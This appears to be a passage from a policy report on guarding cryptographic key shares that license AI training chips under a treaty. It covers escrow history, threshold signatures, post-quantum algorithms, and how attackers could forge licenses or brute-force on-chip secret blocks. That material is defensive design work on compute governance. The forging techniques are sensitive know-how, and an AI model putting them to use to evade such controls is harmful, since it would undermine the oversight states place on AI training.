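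A computer generated the first half of each split at random. It then compared that half with the key bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If the key began 1011 and the random half began 0110, the second half began 1101. Comparing the two halves the same way recovers the key. Either half alone is a random number, as NIST told senators in its *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994).

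Each agent kept its halves in safes with two combination locks, so opening one took two officers. Officers from both agents had to be in the room while technicians programmed the chips, and they could watch the programming but not do it. If one officer left, everyone had to leave, and the room stayed locked until officers from both agents returned. The officers later delivered the halves to the police but had no decryption machine of their own.

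The agents also did not decide whom to wiretap. The police needed legal authority for that, and a government attorney had to confirm it. Under the Attorney General's procedures, the agents were to release the halves when they received the required certification. They checked the paperwork but not the merits of the case. The guard of an AI share could have a similar duty, and could also refuse any instruction that exceeded legal limits.

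Critics objected that the government held both halves. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists this among the main criticisms of the program. Both agents belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to misuse the keys would have had to pressure only two departments. Another secret, the "family key" that revealed a chip's serial number, had even less separation. NIST told the senators that the Justice Department held one half and the FBI, which is part of that department, held the other.

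By June 1994 the administration was looking for possible escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. Others suggested private agents, and the privacy group EPIC's page *Key Escrow* lists a 1995 paper on the idea by the company Trusted Information Systems. The National Research Council warned that private custodians might cut corners to save money, and that criminals might infiltrate them or even set them up. Private custody looks even worse for AI training, because a private custodian's natural customers would be the companies whose training runs it was meant to control.

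The program also had no law establishing it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for why the United States gave up key escrow, including conflict between the executive and Congress, but notes that researchers have hardly assessed how much each contributed. A custodian of AI key shares would have firmer standing if a legislature had created it.

Clipper provides little evidence on whether this kind of custody can resist spies, because few people used the chip. AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices by early 1996, and some of those didn't contain it. Clipper does give an idea of the cost. NIST estimated that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, which is small compared with the cost of one large AI data center.

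### Nuclear codes and chemical weapons

US nuclear command separates the jobs further. The National Security Agency (NSA) produces the codes but can't order an attack. Only the president can do that, and he must first use a code from a card to prove his identity to officers at a military command center. The officers pass the order on to launch crews, who check it against their own sealed codes. The president depends on these people to launch a missile, which they aren't supposed to do without his order.

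These checks establish that an order is genuine, not that it is wise. Someone guarding an AI key share would face the same limitation but have more time. They could read a description of the training run and ask for an explanation if the description didn't match the certificate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one model for how a treaty could handle the choice of agency. Each member must name a "national authority" as its contact with the treaty organization and the other members, but can choose which body that is. The United States chose its State Department, and Britain's authority is in an energy ministry. States can be relaxed about this choice because stealing from another country's authority wouldn't give a thief any chemical weapons. An AI treaty could also let each state choose its agency, but it would need common security standards because a stolen key share would help a thief.

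### The candidates today

The four governments most likely to matter already have bodies that could do some of the work, though none of these bodies was created to hold a share of an AI authorization key.

| Type of body | United States | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence or state cryptography | National Security Agency | State Cryptography Administration | GCHQ | Only in member states |
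| Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security | Ministry of Commerce | Export Control Joint Unit | Mostly in member states |
| AI testing or regulation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberspace Administration of China | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Defense or nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Central Military Commission | Ministry of Defence | Only in member states |

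A signals-intelligence agency is the obvious choice to guard a state's share. The NSA and GCHQ already produce secret keys for their governments and know how foreign services steal them. But insiders can still steal from these agencies, as Edward Snowden, a contractor, did when he copied a large number of NSA documents in 2013. Such an agency would also be spying on the other members, and perhaps trying to steal their shares. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. Other states may worry about any signing equipment that such an agency designs, especially if it also handles their contributions during a refresh.

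Regulators know more about the companies and can build up experience of judging runs, but they are less able to protect a key share. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used forged credentials to break into Microsoft email accounts, including that of the US commerce secretary, whose department controls chip exports. The breach shows that foreign spies already target the department, though an email account is less secure than a vault. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, which gives it a reason to approve American runs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no legal power to forbid them, so it could advise on runs but would need a new law to decide on them.

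A nuclear weapons body is used to armed guards, background checks and two-person rules, so it is a good second guard for a state's share. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether to authorize training, because armed forces want advanced AI for themselves.

The head of government has the authority to decide and can act quickly, but the office is a bad place to keep a secret. Hugh Shelton, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoir that President Clinton's staff lost the card with the nuclear codes for months around 2000. A leader may also want a particular training run to succeed for political reasons.

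Courts last longer than governments and have no obvious stake in a training run, but they don't have vaults for storing a key share, and judges lack the expertise to assess a model's dangers. They could still check whether a decision was lawful. Britain does something similar for its most intrusive surveillance warrants, which need approval from both a minister and a judge.

An independent body could have a single purpose and leaders with fixed terms. It would have to build its security from nothing, and it would be independent only while the government couldn't dismiss its leaders. In the United States, lawyers disagree about how far Congress can protect such officials from dismissal. In China, the Communist Party directs all the bodies in the table, so dividing a share among them would give more protection against foreign spies than against the leadership.

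In a plausible American arrangement, the NSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and a new independent office would be the guards. A regulator would assess each training run, and the president's office would decide whether to authorize it. No source proposes this arrangement, and two of the three guards would still be in the executive branch.

The EU would first have to decide whether it holds one share or its members hold their own. If it holds one, the AI Office could assess training runs, but the EU would have to rely on its members or a new body for a suitable vault.

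### Dividing one state's share

A state that uses several guards can divide its share among them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops US nuclear weapons, worked on this for treaties. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) imagines an action that needs approval from two members of a Russian team and two of an American one, where extra Russians can't make up for a missing American. His *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* adds that each nation can choose its own rule for its team.

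*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes the usual construction, which applies Shamir's method twice. Each group receives one share of the main secret, then treats that share as a new secret and divides it among its members. The second division would make no difference to the chips, so a state could reorganize its custody without changing them.

The same mathematics can separate guarding a state's share from deciding whether to use it. *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) gives an example in which the United States can veto an action but can't start it without two of three allies. A state could apply the same rule to its own share by requiring the decision-maker and two of three agencies to take part.

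In the earlier small example, State 1's share after the refresh was 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Suppose the decision-maker receives the random number 8. The rest of the share is 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6. The state divides this 6 among three agencies with the line 6 + 4*x*, which gives them 10, 3 and 7. The first two agencies can recover the 6 by computing 2·10 − 3 = 17, which is 6. Adding the decision-maker's 8 gives 14, which is 3, the state's share. All three agencies together can't find the share without the decision-maker, who can't find it alone either.

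Since every step is a sum, each office could probably compute part of the state's contribution to a signature, just as each state computes part of the signature. Then nobody would have to reassemble the share. A real protocol for this would need its own security proof.

Whoever creates the pieces normally sees the whole share. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, point out that earlier schemes all relied on one party whom everyone trusted, and they propose a way to do without it. With a multisignature, the agencies could generate the state's key jointly. With a threshold signature, a state's share is the sum of a number it picks itself and numbers it receives from the other states. A different agency could handle each number and divide it among the others, so that no agency ever had the total.

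Applying Shamir's method twice is simple, and states should be wary of cleverer substitutes. *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026) examines flawed schemes that were supposed to enforce a minimum for each group in a single calculation. If the rule required four people, with at least two from each team, these schemes let any four people recover the secret, even if they all belonged to the same team. If one team had four or more members, any two people could recover it.

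### Splits and copies

To compare the arrangements, suppose that each vault has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction each year, and that all these risks are independent. The rates are invented, as before.

| Arrangement | Vaults | Yearly chance that a thief gets the share | Yearly chance that the state loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Two full copies | 2 | 9.8% | 0.3% |
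| Two pieces, both needed | 2 | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Two pieces, each with a backup | 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Three pieces, any two needed | 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A second full copy nearly doubles the risk of theft, because a thief can rob either vault. With three pieces, any two of which restore the share, a thief has to rob two vaults in the same year. If each vault has a 5% chance of being robbed in a year, the chance of that is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This arrangement also reduces the risk of loss, so the state doesn't need full backups. Clipper used two pieces with backups, which takes one more vault and does about as well.

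Splitting each state's share among its own agencies would also make the whole system safer. With yearly refresh and a quorum of three out of five, a participating state would have a 13% chance over ten years of stealing the two other shares it needed. If every state split its share among three agencies and refreshed the pieces yearly, that chance would fall to about 0.3%, compared with 1.3% if states refreshed undivided shares monthly.

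These figures depend on the agencies being independent, but the three agencies might buy the same device, have the same office vet their staff, or take orders from the same leader. If there were also a 1% chance each year that one spy or supplier could reach all three agencies in a state, the yearly risk to that state's share would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%. The participating state's ten-year chance would also be about 1.7%.

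People also become careless when they expect someone else to check. In August 2007, a US bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads without its crew knowing. The ground crew, a control center and the navigator had each skipped a check that could have revealed the warheads.

Distrust's *Quorum Key Management*, a guide from a security company, assumes that at least one member of the team is always compromised. It tells organizations to ask how many members they can lose and how many an attacker would have to threaten. If two of three pieces are needed, the organization can lose one member, and an attacker would have to threaten two. Distrust also gives each official a card that unlocks a second card kept at a guarded site, so neither kidnapping the official nor breaking into the site is enough on its own.

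### What other states could ask to know

The other members have a legitimate interest in how a state guards its share, since a thief will look for the worst-guarded shares. But a state that described its vaults in full would help those members' spies.

A state can safely reveal a good deal about how it holds its share. Denning and Smid published the number of officers, locks and copies in the Clipper system in a magazine, because the safety of the keys didn't depend on hiding the procedure. States could reasonably be required to disclose which body signs, who can instruct it, whether an ally hosts any equipment, and who supplied the devices. Naming the suppliers would show whether several states were relying on the same one. States could keep the locations of the vaults and the names of the custodians secret.

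Common standards could cover the rest. Draft US criteria from 1995 for escrow agents, which the National Research Council reprints, required that no failure by a single person, procedure or mechanism could compromise a key. This requirement would suit an AI treaty. But they also required at least two copies of every key or piece to be kept in separate places, which would increase the risk of theft and make old shares harder to erase.

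Members may also want to inspect one another's signing devices. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body review or develop a trusted design for the chips' security hardware, with every choice justified so that nobody can secretly add a weakness. Doing the same for signing devices would build trust, though the body would have to review several designs so that the states' devices didn't all share one flaw. States could also watch one another's key ceremonies, as the public can watch those for the internet's root key, though they might not want foreign intelligence officers in the room.

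### When the government changes

After an ordinary election, the guards can stay in place while the decision-maker's piece passes to someone new. The outgoing officials may have kept a copy of that piece, so the state should replace all the domestic pieces on the day the new government takes office. It can do this without involving the other states, because its share stays the same.

An attack that kills a country's leaders is harder to plan for. Simmons describes a missile base where twelve officers hold pieces of a launch code that are useless even if they combine them all. In a crisis, their commander can send one more piece, after which any two officers can launch the missiles. A government could give its deputies dormant pieces of its share in the same way. To withdraw the permission, the commander has to change the launch code. Similarly, a state that had activated its deputies' pieces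 would need the other states to refresh all the shares to be sure that those pieces no longer worked.

For AI, such a plan may create more risk than it removes, because activating the pieces gives spies more people to target. It would be more useful under a treaty that requires unanimity.

People planning a coup would find it harder to seize a share divided among agencies with different chiefs in different cities. They could still threaten the custodians, and once they controlled the country they would probably control its data centers too. The other states could respond by leaving the share out of the next refresh or, in a multisignature scheme, by revoking the state's key.

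Other states might disagree about who a state's government is. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the ousted government's representatives kept Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations for years. If the other states handed a share to new rulers, they would be taking sides. Suspending the share avoids that and gives nobody a new power to approve training runs, so it seems a better rule while a dispute lasts.

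Full copies are especially dangerous in a civil war because each side could get one and sign as the state. If signing requires two of three pieces and nobody has copied them, at most one side can sign.

A country may also break up. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes for launching the long-range missiles. An AI treaty could name one successor to take over the share and let the other new states apply for membership. If every successor inherited a share automatically, a country could gain votes by dividing itself.

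The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing. Under an AI treaty with the same notice period and monthly refreshes, a departing state could receive about three more working shares while caring less and less about the agreement. The other states could suspend its share as soon as it gave notice, but then a state that wanted to leave would have a reason to hide its plans.

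## Chips that outlive their cryptographic algorithms

Good custody protects a key share from thieves, but it doesn't help if someone can calculate the private key from the public key, which is stored openly in every chip.

### A key that nobody has to steal

In the small example, three states shared the private key 7. A simplified version of the matching public key is 2⁷, or 128, which is 13 modulo 23. An attacker who sees the 13 can try one power of 2 after another until the seventh gives 13 modulo 23. The states could meanwhile refresh their shares from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, but the public key would still be 13 and the private key 7.

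With real keys, such a search would take impractically long. ECDSA replaces the powers with a similar repeated operation on the points of an elliptic curve, and the best known method for an ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. A large quantum computer could use a shortcut, published by Peter Shor in 1994, that works by finding repetition. In the example, 2^*a* · 13^*b* modulo 23 is 1 when *a* and *b* are both zero, and again when *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, because 16 · 13 = 208 = 9 · 23 + 1. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and 13 is 2 raised to the private key. So 4 plus the private key must be a multiple of 11, and the key is 7.

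Petrie's main security block checks ECDSA signatures with a fixed circuit and a hardwired public key, so neither the algorithm nor the key can change. His list of possible attacks includes attacks with quantum computers, and he recommends that some blocks on every chip resist these.

A larger quorum hardly slows this attack. A threshold signature has one public key no matter how many states must sign, so the attacker has to break only one key. With a multisignature and a quorum of three, the attacker has to break three. If ten batches of chips have separate keys, the attacker needs ten calculations to break them all.

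The states might never learn of the attack, because it requires no break-in. A log of approvals could expose a forged run certificate if the chips required proof of logging and the log's signatures used an algorithm that the attacker couldn't break.

### How large the quantum computer must be

Estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed have fallen quickly. They usually count logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected units, each built from many physical qubits. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, October 2025) estimates that breaking P-256, a common elliptic curve, takes about 4,300 logical qubits.

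A few months later, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, put the number at 1,200 for a similar curve in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They calculate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in 18 to 23 minutes. An earlier estimate was about 9 million physical qubits. They withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist and have the stated size.

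Other types of hardware might need fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 26,000 physical qubits on a neutral-atom machine. Babbush and colleagues expect such machines to run 100 to 1,000 times slower than superconducting ones. That may be too slow to attack a cryptocurrency payment that settles in ten minutes, but a hardwired licensing key is exposed for years, so an attacker could spend a month on it.

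Nobody has built a machine close to these sizes. Current devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, and those make too many errors (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*). But the circuits keep improving. In an open contest to shrink the main step of the attack, the best entry by late July 2026 had cut the combined resources it needs by more than half, partly with the help of AI.

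An algorithm can also fail without a quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues describe attacks that broke SIKE and Rainbow, two schemes designed to resist quantum attack, on ordinary computers. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a newer signature scheme, withdrew it after a published attack, although it had survived two rounds of evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. So replacing ECDSA with one new algorithm would leave the chips dependent on that algorithm staying secure.

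### Official deadlines and the life of a chip

On October 27, 2026, NIST finalized its timetable for retiring algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST will deprecate ECDSA and similar algorithms after 2030 (users may continue at their own risk) and disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive US federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) says previous changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

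The National Security Agency (NSA) sets earlier dates for US national security systems. According to Stern's March 2026 slides, the dates are 2027 for new purchases, 2030 for all equipment to be capable of quantum resistance, and 2031 for the systems themselves. Under the EU's roadmap, member states should protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, according to Żarski and colleagues.

None of these rules would bind an international agreement on AI chips, but they indicate how long governments are willing to trust ECDSA. If a manufacturer started adding Petrie's blocks in late 2026, the first chips might appear between late 2027 and late 2030. Petrie plans for five years of licensing, which would end between late 2032 and late 2035. At the latest date, licensing would end just as NIST disallows the chips' only signature algorithm. The US government couldn't normally buy these chips for its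 national security systems.

Old chips may also stay useful for longer than expected. Petrie and Aarne note that newer chips would take longer to displace them if computing power grew more slowly. Ansari also cites a slower deployment schedule, with up to four years of development and four more before such hardware is widespread.

Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption in one respect. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, but a license forged in 2036 doesn't affect a run that the states refused in 2030. The states would be safe if every chip stopped accepting ECDSA signatures before the first attack, but a chip with ECDSA hardwired can't make that change.

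Some of the states' messages already need protection from future quantum computers. When states generate a threshold key together, they send one another encrypted numbers. A spy who recorded those messages and decrypted them in 2036 could reconstruct the key, even if the key belonged to a quantum-resistant scheme. The states should therefore use quantum-resistant encryption from their first key ceremony, or carry the numbers by hand.

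### The replacements and their sizes

NIST has approved two kinds of quantum-resistant signature. One kind, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other kind relies only on hash functions and includes SLH-DSA, which is for general use, as well as LMS and XMSS. LMS and XMSS have much smaller signatures than SLH-DSA, but the signer must keep track of which keys it has already used.

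Regenscheid (2026) warns in slides for NIST that the larger keys and signatures may cause problems where bandwidth is limited. The table shows typical sizes. The table's LMS key can sign 32,768 times and its XMSS key 65,536 times.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Circuit for checking | Signing by several states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 | 64 | About 9,000 gates | Threshold protocols in wide use |
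| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Large, mainly because of memory | New threshold protocols |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Larger still | New threshold protocols |
| SLH-DSA, small version | 32 | 7,856 | Mostly a hash circuit | Separate signatures |
| LMS | 48 | 1,020 | Mostly a hash circuit | Separate signatures, each with its own count |
| XMSS | 52 | 1,636 | Mostly a hash circuit | Separate signatures, each with its own count |

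Bandwidth seems manageable for AI data centers. At Petrie's rate of 2,000 licenses a day, ML-DSA-44 signatures would total about 5 megabytes per chip each day, and SLH-DSA signatures about 16 megabytes. A chip exchanges far more data than that during training.

Circuit size is a bigger constraint. Petrie's whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. A circuit can check an ML-DSA signature piece by piece, but each piece is a list of 256 numbers of up to 23 bits. Storing one list takes about 35,000 transistors, at six per bit of ordinary on-chip memory, not counting the circuits that do the arithmetic. A compact circuit for the hash function SHA-256 has around 10,000 gates, about as many as Petrie's ECDSA circuit. LMS, which is based on hashing, therefore looks like the easiest replacement to fit into a small block.

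ML-DSA could still fit if each chip had fewer blocks. A thousand blocks of 400,000 transistors would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors, the same as 10,000 of Petrie's blocks. An attacker would then have a thousand circuits to tamper with instead of ten thousand. These are rough estimates, since nobody has published a design for such a block.

### Keys that may sign only once

LMS and XMSS have small signatures, but each signature uses up a one-time key, and signing two messages with the same one-time key lets others forge a signature on a third. ECDSA doesn't have this danger in the same form.

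Suppose a signer wants to sign a digit from 0 to 15. The signer picks two secret numbers, hashes each 15 times in a row, and publishes the two final values. To sign the digit 5, the signer reveals the 5th value in the first chain and the 10th in the second, so that the positions add up to 15. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the first value 10 more times and the second 5 more times, then comparing the results with the published values.

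A forger who wants to change the 5 to a 7 needs the 7th value in the first chain and the 8th in the second. Hashing the 5th value twice gives the 7th. But the signer has revealed only the 10th value in the second chain, and nobody can run the hash backwards to get the 8th.

If the signer later signs the digit 9 with the same chains, the signature reveals the 9th value in the first chain and the 6th in the second. The forger now has the 5th value in the first chain and the 6th in the second, and can hash forward from both to sign 6, 7 or 8. Real signatures use dozens of chains to sign a message's fingerprint, but reusing the chains weakens them in the same way.

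LMS and XMSS group thousands of one-time keys under one public key, and a counter records which ones the signer has used. SLH-DSA needs no counter because it chooses from so many keys that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely, but this makes its signatures much longer. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft of additional SLH-DSA versions that allow shorter signatures by limiting how many times each key can sign.

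The largest LMS tree holds about 33.6 million one-time keys. A million chips with Petrie's blocks would need 2 billion licenses a day and would exhaust the tree in 24 minutes. Run certificates suit LMS much better because, at 20 a week, a key with 32,768 signatures would last more than 30 years. The quorum could also sign one hash tree that covers a billion nonces, as described earlier, and use only two one-time keys a day.

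NSA guidance similarly allows LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, which happens rarely and under tight control, but requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general.

Restoring from a backup is the most likely cause of accidental key reuse. Suppose a state's signing device has used 400 one-time keys when it fails, but the latest backup recorded only 380. The restored device would use the next 20 keys a second time. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), a draft guide for operators, recommends dedicated hardware with counters that cannot run backwards. It also warns that storage media decay over the 10 to 20 years such keys may have to last, and that each new generation of staff needs training.

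One remedy is to give each state several LMS keys and keep the unused spares in a vault. If a device fails, the state abandons its key and starts on a spare, so it doesn't have to restore a count. Chips with a hardwired trust anchor must contain all the public keys when they are made. LMS public keys are short, so five for each of five states would take only about 9,600 bits of mask ROM.

A public log of approvals would also help expose key reuse, because every signature includes the number of its one-time key. If two entries from the same state had the same number, everyone could see that the key was no longer safe. A state might reuse a key deliberately so that it could later deny an approval and blame a forger.

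### Joint signing with ML-DSA

Hash-based schemes work well for multisignatures but are awkward for threshold signatures, because hashing destroys the additive structure that lets states sign with shares of one key. ML-DSA keeps that structure but introduces another difficulty.

An ML-DSA signature contains the sum of a random mask and a multiple of the private key, much like the earlier Schnorr example. But the numbers in this sum have to stay within a fixed range, since large ones could reveal something about the key. If they fall outside it, the signer discards the attempt and starts again. When several states sign, the recovery formula multiplies their contributions by large factors, which can push nearly every attempt outside the range.

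*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) uses Shamir's method to divide the random mask, as well as the key, among the signers. Each state sends its part without multiplying it by a factor. A combiner applies the factors at the end, and the large terms then cancel in the total. This produces a standard signature of about 3.3 kilobytes, which a chip with an ordinary ML-DSA checker could accept.

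Kao tested groups from 2-of-3 to 32-of-45. Between 21% and 45% of signing attempts succeeded, about the same as with a single signer or slightly more. With a 3-of-5 quorum, producing a valid signature took 6 to 22 milliseconds, depending on the version. One version allows each signer several minutes to respond, which would suit officials who review a request before approving it.

The scheme still has limits for a treaty between rivals:

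- A trusted dealer creates the shares and therefore sees the whole key.
- The fastest version relies on a coordinator inside tamper-resistant hardware, and another relies on at least one of two designated computers being honest.
- The security proofs assume that the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts.

Kao includes a protocol for refreshing the shares. Refresh is meant to stop a thief who steals shares from one state after another over the years, but Kao's main proofs cover a different attacker. States would want a proof that refresh stops this kind of thief before relying on it.

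Kao's comparison with other schemes suggests that a small group of states has alternatives. Two of these schemes produce standard signatures for quorums of up to six and need no trusted dealer. Kao presents the limit of six as a shortcoming because many organizations want 16 of 32 signers or more, but five states with a quorum of three would be well within it.

NIST has not yet standardized threshold ML-DSA. It has issued a call for threshold schemes, including ones for ML-DSA, with specifications and working code that others can analyze. The call is meant to collect and study designs, and any standard would come later. Until then, a multisignature with ML-DSA or LMS needs less new cryptography, but it makes licenses longer and does not allow shares to be refreshed across states.

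### Requiring two algorithms

A chip could require two signatures on every license, one with ECDSA and one with a quantum-resistant algorithm. A forger would have to break both algorithms. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST's final report permits hybrids of old and new algorithms, though they need more computing power.

The chip must require valid signatures from both algorithms. If it accepted either one, for example to stay compatible with older equipment, a forger could attack the weaker algorithm. Suppose each algorithm has a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life and the two failures are independent. The chance that forgery becomes possible is then 1% if the chip requires both signatures and 19% if it accepts either. However, requiring both gives saboteurs a second set of keys to destroy.

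Mixing block designs, as Petrie recommends, can achieve the same effect without putting two checkers in each block. Half the blocks could check ECDSA signatures and the other half LMS signatures. The designs must use different algorithms. ECDSA blocks with different layouts might have different hardware flaws, but one quantum computer would defeat them all.

### Updating the code that checks signatures

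A more flexible option is to check signatures with software that the states can replace. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor can already run general-purpose code and accept approved updates. If someone found an attack that weakened ML-DSA in 2032, the states could send new checking software to every chip instead of waiting for the chips to wear out.

Allowing updates to the chip's license checker adds a route of attack, because whoever can sign an update can install a checker that accepts anything. If the chip checks updates with ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an update and bypass the stronger algorithm that protects the licenses. The update check therefore needs the most conservative algorithm on the chip. LMS seems a good choice, since the states would sign few updates and its security depends only on a hash function.

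The chip also needs spare memory and speed for algorithms that don't exist when it leaves the factory. A processor designed around 64-byte signatures might have no room for one of 7,856 bytes. Updates suit a guarantee processor better than Petrie's small blocks, because replaceable code in each of 10,000 blocks would take more space and make every block harder to audit.

States would have to finish such a change before anyone could break the old algorithm. After a break, chips that still trusted the algorithm could not distinguish the states' update from a forged one. A standby ECDSA key would give little protection, even if the chips stored only its fingerprint. Its public half would stay secret until the states used the key, but a thief could then calculate the private half in about 20 minutes and direct the thief's own chips to a false successor.

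### Blocks that share a secret with the authorizer

Petrie's backup blocks that each share a 256-bit secret with the authorizer use no public keys. The block keeps its secret in antifuses, and the authorizer answers each nonce by encrypting it with AES-256, a standard cipher. Quantum computers threaten such ciphers much less than they threaten public-key algorithms. Żarski and colleagues put a quantum search for an AES-256 key at about 2¹²⁸ consecutive steps, far more than any machine could perform.

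With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, the authorizer's database would contain 10 billion keys and take up 320 gigabytes. But a thief would need only the keys for their own chips, which would take up 1.6 gigabytes for a covert site with 5,000 chips.

The authorizer could shrink the database by calculating every block's key from one master key. But a leak of that key would expose every block, as the HDCP leak did for video devices.

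To divide control among states, each block could have five secrets, one for each state, and require correct answers from any three. Each state would then guard its own 320-gigabyte database, and a thief would need matching entries from three of them. The blocks would need five times as many antifuses for secrets. Petrie doesn't discuss this arrangement. As with all his antifuse designs, the states couldn't replace a secret once it had leaked.

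An owner could also attack the secrets on the chip by opening it and trying to read its antifuses. Each block has its own secret, so reading one would unlock only that block, and the owner would have to repeat the work thousands of times per chip.

### A block without cryptography

Petrie's block with 10,000 secret bits would survive even if every cipher and signature scheme were broken. In the worst case, five years of monthly licenses, with some extra ones after crashes, reveal half the bits. An attacker then needs roughly 2²⁵ guesses to forge the 50 bits of a new license, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

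An attacker might do better by requesting a new nonce after every wrong guess. For each bit, the attacker has a 50% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is 75%. The chance of getting all 50 bits right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, success takes 20 days on average, and all the blocks on a chip could be attacked at once. Since each success allows a month of use, the attacker could almost keep the chip running.

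This calculation isn't in Petrie's paper, and it relies on the worst case for revealed bits. Storing 20,000 bits in each block instead of 10,000 would raise the average time from 20 days to about 500 years. The database for 10 billion blocks would only double, from 12.5 to 25 terabytes.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia had to repair its identity cards after an algorithm failed. Each card contains a chip with private keys, which citizens use to sign documents and log in to government services. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that a software library from Infineon, whose chips also had the EUCLEAK flaw, generated weak RSA keys. They named their attack on these keys ROCA.

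An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. Infineon's library picked primes of a special form to save time, which left far fewer possibilities to search. The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. As with a quantum attack, the attacker needed only the public key, not access to the card.

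The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers warned the government at the end of August. The government closed its public directory of keys, which made attacks harder, and suspended the certificates on the affected cards in early November. By the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed almost 500,000 cards, many of them over the internet, and the rest lost their electronic functions.

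Estonia could repair the cards because their chips also supported elliptic-curve signatures. New software generated elliptic-curve keys and stopped using Infineon's flawed RSA library. If the cards had supported only RSA with that library, the government would have had to replace them all.

AI chips with a second algorithm already built in could make the same kind of switch. But Estonia's cardholders wanted the repair because they were the possible victims, while a chip owner working with the forger would not want it. Hiding the public keys wouldn't work either, since the owner has the chip. Estonia also had time because an attacker had to pay to break each card's key separately, whereas breaking a single licensing key would unlock every chip that relies on it.

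### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

A second repair shows how slowly a fleet of computers changes even when the deadline is known. Most PCs built since 2012 use Microsoft certificates from 2011 to check the software that starts the machine. Two of those certificates expired in June 2026 and a third in October. Microsoft created replacements in 2023, which left three years to distribute them to hundreds of millions of computers.

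Microsoft had to collect signed approvals for the update from many PC manufacturers. Each PC has a platform key that usually belongs to its manufacturer, and this key must sign any change to the keys that control the Secure Boot lists. Some older PCs also needed new firmware, which their manufacturers might no longer provide.

Computers that missed the update still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but they can't get new protections for the startup process, including new revocations. That was a sensible choice for home computers. AI chips that missed a similar update would keep running normally but receive no further key revocations from the states. If those chips stopped working instead, honest owners whose supplier had gone out of business would lose the use of their hardware.

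The 2023 certificates also use RSA. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits of an error-resistant type could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days. On NIST's timetable, the PC industry will have to replace its certificates again by 2035 with ones that use a new algorithm, and many of today's machines may not be able to check them.
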